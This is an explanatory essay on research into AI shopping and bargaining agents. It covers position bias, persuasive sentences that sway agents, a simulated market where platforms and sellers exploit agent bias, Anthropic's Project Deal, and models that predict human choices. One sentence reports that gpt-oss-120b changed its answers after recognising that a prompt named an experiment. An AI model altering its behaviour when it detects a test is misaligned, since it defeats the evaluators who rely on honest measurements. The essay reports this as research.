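These measurements can go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. The marketing site Agile Brand Guide, in *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, reports a larger shift from the same line of research. GPT-4.1 chose one brand of phone case 63% of the time, but its successor chose that brand 5% of the time and a different one 95%. Cooperation in games changed just as abruptly between model versions, and a seller would have no warning of either change.

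The general pattern has persisted, though the details have changed. A later poster on ACES by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview (all 2025). It again reports that position effects differ between models, that a "Sponsored" label lowers sales and that the shop's endorsement raises them.

Longer reasoning seems to reduce position bias. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on people. The agents searched more widely than people do, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it reduces people's. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. People don't show this pattern, but researchers have often found it when models read long texts. Once the agents had inspected the products, position affected their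 choices mainly when they reasoned little. An agent set to a cheap, fast mode may therefore be more biased than one whose owner pays for more reasoning.

### Are agents more biased than people, or more consistent?

ACES has no human participants, so it can't show whether people would respond as strongly. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models and 30 people on similar choices. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the basket. In two-thirds of the trials, one page carried an extra sentence designed to influence the choice, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that the product was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter.

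The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature raised the chance that a model or person would choose a product. All the models are from 2025.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra sentence | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | −2 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 13 |
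| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 89 |

Nearly all the models responded far more strongly to ratings than people did, and most also responded more strongly to price. GPT-4.1 Nano was an exception and almost always bought whichever product it saw first.

The results for the extra sentences don't support Cherep and colleagues' claim that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension. In the only version of the experiment that people also took, just eight of the 17 models responded to those sentences more strongly than people did. The effect was much larger when the two products had the same rating and price, reaching 62 points for GPT-4o (2024), but the researchers didn't test people on this version. People might also follow a Wirecutter recommendation when nothing else separates two products, and that would be sensible.

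Greater consistency can also look like a stronger preference, as it can with loss aversion, so a strong response isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a better rating adds 0.2 to a product's score. If two products are otherwise equal, the logit rule predicts that a shopper will choose the better-rated one 55% of the time. For a shopper with the same preferences but a tenth of the noise, the difference becomes 2 instead of 0.2, and the predicted share rises to 88%.

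Less noise can't be the whole explanation, because it would strengthen every response without changing their ranking. People responded about twice as strongly to price as to ratings, while o3 responded five times as strongly to ratings as to price. However, neither human effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the human ranking is uncertain.

The agents often behaved as if their rule was to choose the product with the higher rating and consider price only when the ratings were equal. When Cherep and colleagues matched the ratings, the effect of a lower price rose from 30 to 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick. In some trials, six models were also given one sentence about what the user cared about, which could replace this rule entirely. Recommendations lost almost all their influence when the models were told that the user didn't trust experts, but the models nearly always bought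 the recommended product when told that the user valued experts highly.

Owners can apparently change what an agent looks for much more easily than they can stop it from favouring a position. In both studies, as in the shopping experiment by Sun and colleagues, human behaviour predicted the direction of many effects fairly well, but it poorly predicted how agents weigh one feature against another.

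### A simulated market that exploits its shoppers

A shop that controls the order of products could profit from an agent's position bias by selling the top places. Affonso examined this possibility in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation of one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. No language model took part. A formula stands in for the agent:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses for position, labels and persuasive descriptions

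The simulation uses assumed numbers, not measurements of an agent. It gives the first product on the list a position bonus of 1.30, which multiplies its odds of purchase by e^1.30, or about 3.7. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and at the same price a perfect product scores 0.15 more than a worthless one, which multiplies its odds by 1.16. If the two cost the same, and the worthless product is first while the perfect one is in the middle of the list, the simulated agent is about three times as likely to buy the worthless one.

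The platform decides how much the ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' bids. The sellers decide how much to bid and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the agent. Both learn by trial and error, repeating whatever has earned them the most, and neither communicates with the other. Affonso measures the result for consumers as the quality of the product they get minus its price.

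| Who learns | Change in consumers' benefit |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, consumers lose more than twice the 17.4% that the two effects would add up to, because each strategy makes the other more damaging. When the platform ranks by quality, sellers of good products earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, which helps consumers find those products. Once bids decide the ranking, a seller with a poor product can buy a high position, where a persuasive description also works best. Affonso calls this tacit collusion and argues that competition law would miss it because there is no agreement to find.

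The simulation shows how such a problem could arise, but 37.1% is not a forecast. Affonso justifies the large position bonus with ACES, in which Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the top row by 77% to 23%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fitted scores imply a split of only about 59% to 41%. ACES also placed products in random positions, so the split measures the effect of position alone and can't support Affonso's claim that position matters eight to ten times as much as quality and price.

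Price has little effect on the simulated agent's choices. The most expensive of its six products costs about 53% more than the cheapest, but this difference lowers the odds of purchase by only 5%. The same price increase would halve the odds for Claude Sonnet 4 in ACES.

The agent also gives little weight to quality and price, which distorts the comparison. In the starting market, the best product is first on the list, so position bias steers the agent towards it and consumers get a benefit of 0.303. Exploitation reduces this to 0.191. An unbiased agent, with the same weights but no bonuses, would choose almost at random among the six products, and consumers would get only about 0.14. On these assumptions, consumers would be worse off with an unbiased agent than with a biased one that everybody exploits. A simulation using the weights measured in ACES would be more informative about real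 shops.

Checking the agent's choices offers some protection. When consumers overrode half of the agent's recommendations in the simulation, their loss fell to 15.1%. But people bring their own biases to the final choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses an AI that knows what each consumer wants and shows them the two best products. Even when the better product is ranked first, seeing the two together can lead the consumer to choose the worse one. Letting the AI buy directly removes this distortion, but the analysis assumes that the AI selects the best product. The agents in ACES sometimes failed to do so even when one product was plainly better.

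### Haggling for real people

Bargaining agents work from instructions written by people, which adds another source of human behaviour. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 for it elsewhere, and the buyer could get a car from a dealer for $22,000. A deal at $20,500 gave the seller a gain of $2,500 and the buyer $1,500, and neither gained anything if they failed to agree. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, tested them in as many practice negotiations as they liked, and earned a bonus based on the gains. In a separate task, people haggled over the same car themselves.

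*Agentic Interactions* reports that the agents' results varied at least as much as those of human negotiators, even though the participants who wrote the agents' instructions all had the same goal. The participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. Some of the characteristics had the opposite effect when people bargained for themselves. A person's record as a negotiator may therefore be a poor guide to how well their agent will do.

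An agent can act on a human bias because its user wrote the bias into the prompt, even if the model doesn't share a human mechanism or imitate its training text. For example, a user who thinks only an even split is fair might tell the agent to accept one. Many of the agents' negotiations did end in an even split, though a model could also reach that outcome without such an instruction.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent, and the agents posted advertisements and haggled on Slack without human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

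The company ran four versions of this market at once and told participants only at the end which one was real. In the real market and one other, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was.

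The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic acknowledges that the price differences may partly reflect which deals the models pursued. A better agent may find more promising buyers as well as bargain better. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes the models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more.

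Instructions seemed to matter much less than in the car negotiations. Participants who requested aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggression, and it notes that this is somewhat in tension with the results of Imas and colleagues.

Adjusting for asking prices could hide a real effect. A high opening price is one way to bargain aggressively, and it worked on every model that Takenami and colleagues tested. If aggressive sellers got more because their asking prices acted as anchors, the adjustment would remove that effect. But those sellers might equally have been selling better goods. Giving the same item a random asking price in each of several markets would separate the two explanations.

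The experiments also varied different things. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates differences due to the person, the prompt and the company that supplies the model. Imas and colleagues kept the model fixed in their main comparison and gave people time to write and test a detailed strategy, whereas the agents in Project Deal worked from interviews of less than ten minutes. Better instructions might have mattered more in Project Deal, but Imas and colleagues also report that better models made little difference in their negotiations. Neither study explains why the two disagree about the effect of better models.

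One exchange in Project Deal looks like imitation. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, an agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place, where it had acquired an interesting chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Classified advertisements are a familiar kind of text, so imitation should produce human-like behaviour here, including details that make no sense for an AI. But none of these experiments tests whether agents show a classic bias such as the endowment effect. Researchers could test for that effect by having an agent price the same snowboard once for its owner and once for a possible buyer.

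### Predicting people instead of replacing them

Good imitation may be enough for a model to forecast what people will do, because it only needs to give the answers they would give, even if it reaches them differently.

There is encouraging evidence for this use. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, whose study appeared in Nature in 2026, asked GPT-4 to predict the results of survey experiments with American participants. In their 2024 draft, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85 across 70 experiments. The correlation was no lower for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so recall can't explain the result. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that predicted every effect to be twice its true size would still have a perfect correlation.

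Further training can make a language model better at predicting people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Marcel Binz and a large team trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, and it could also predict choices when the researchers changed the story around a task. These predictions are useful whether or not Centaur's internal process resembles a person's.

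However, success on many experiments doesn't guarantee success on the next one. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money. Each player gets what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one unit less than the other. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19, but if they expect that, they will ask for 18. A player's request therefore shows how many steps ahead they think. Nearly all the methods the researchers tried failed to reproduce the spread of human answers, and the reasons for failure varied unpredictably with details such as the language of the prompt and the role it gave the model.

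Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a broader negative conclusion in their review, *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*. They report that simulated economic agents are less loss averse than people and favour immediate rewards more. They also warn that a model may recognise a test and change its answers, as gpt-oss-120b did when a prompt named the experiment. Most of their evidence comes from models released before 2025, and some of it, such as a model's low score in diagnosing patients, concerns skill more than resemblance to people.

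In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of using language models to simulate people. Researchers can improve the prompts until the answers look human, which may be good enough for exploring ideas. To draw firm conclusions about people, they should also collect some human answers and use them to correct the model's.

Suppose a shop asks a model to predict the choices of 10,000 customers, and the model predicts that 60% will choose a certain product. The shop also asks 500 of those customers, picked at random, to make the choice. The model predicted 61% for this group, but only 52% choose the product. The model was 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 51%. This correction makes the forecast match what people choose, so it would be useless if the customers sent AI agents to shop for them. The shop would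 have to test the agents, and repeat the test whenever a developer updated the model they run on.
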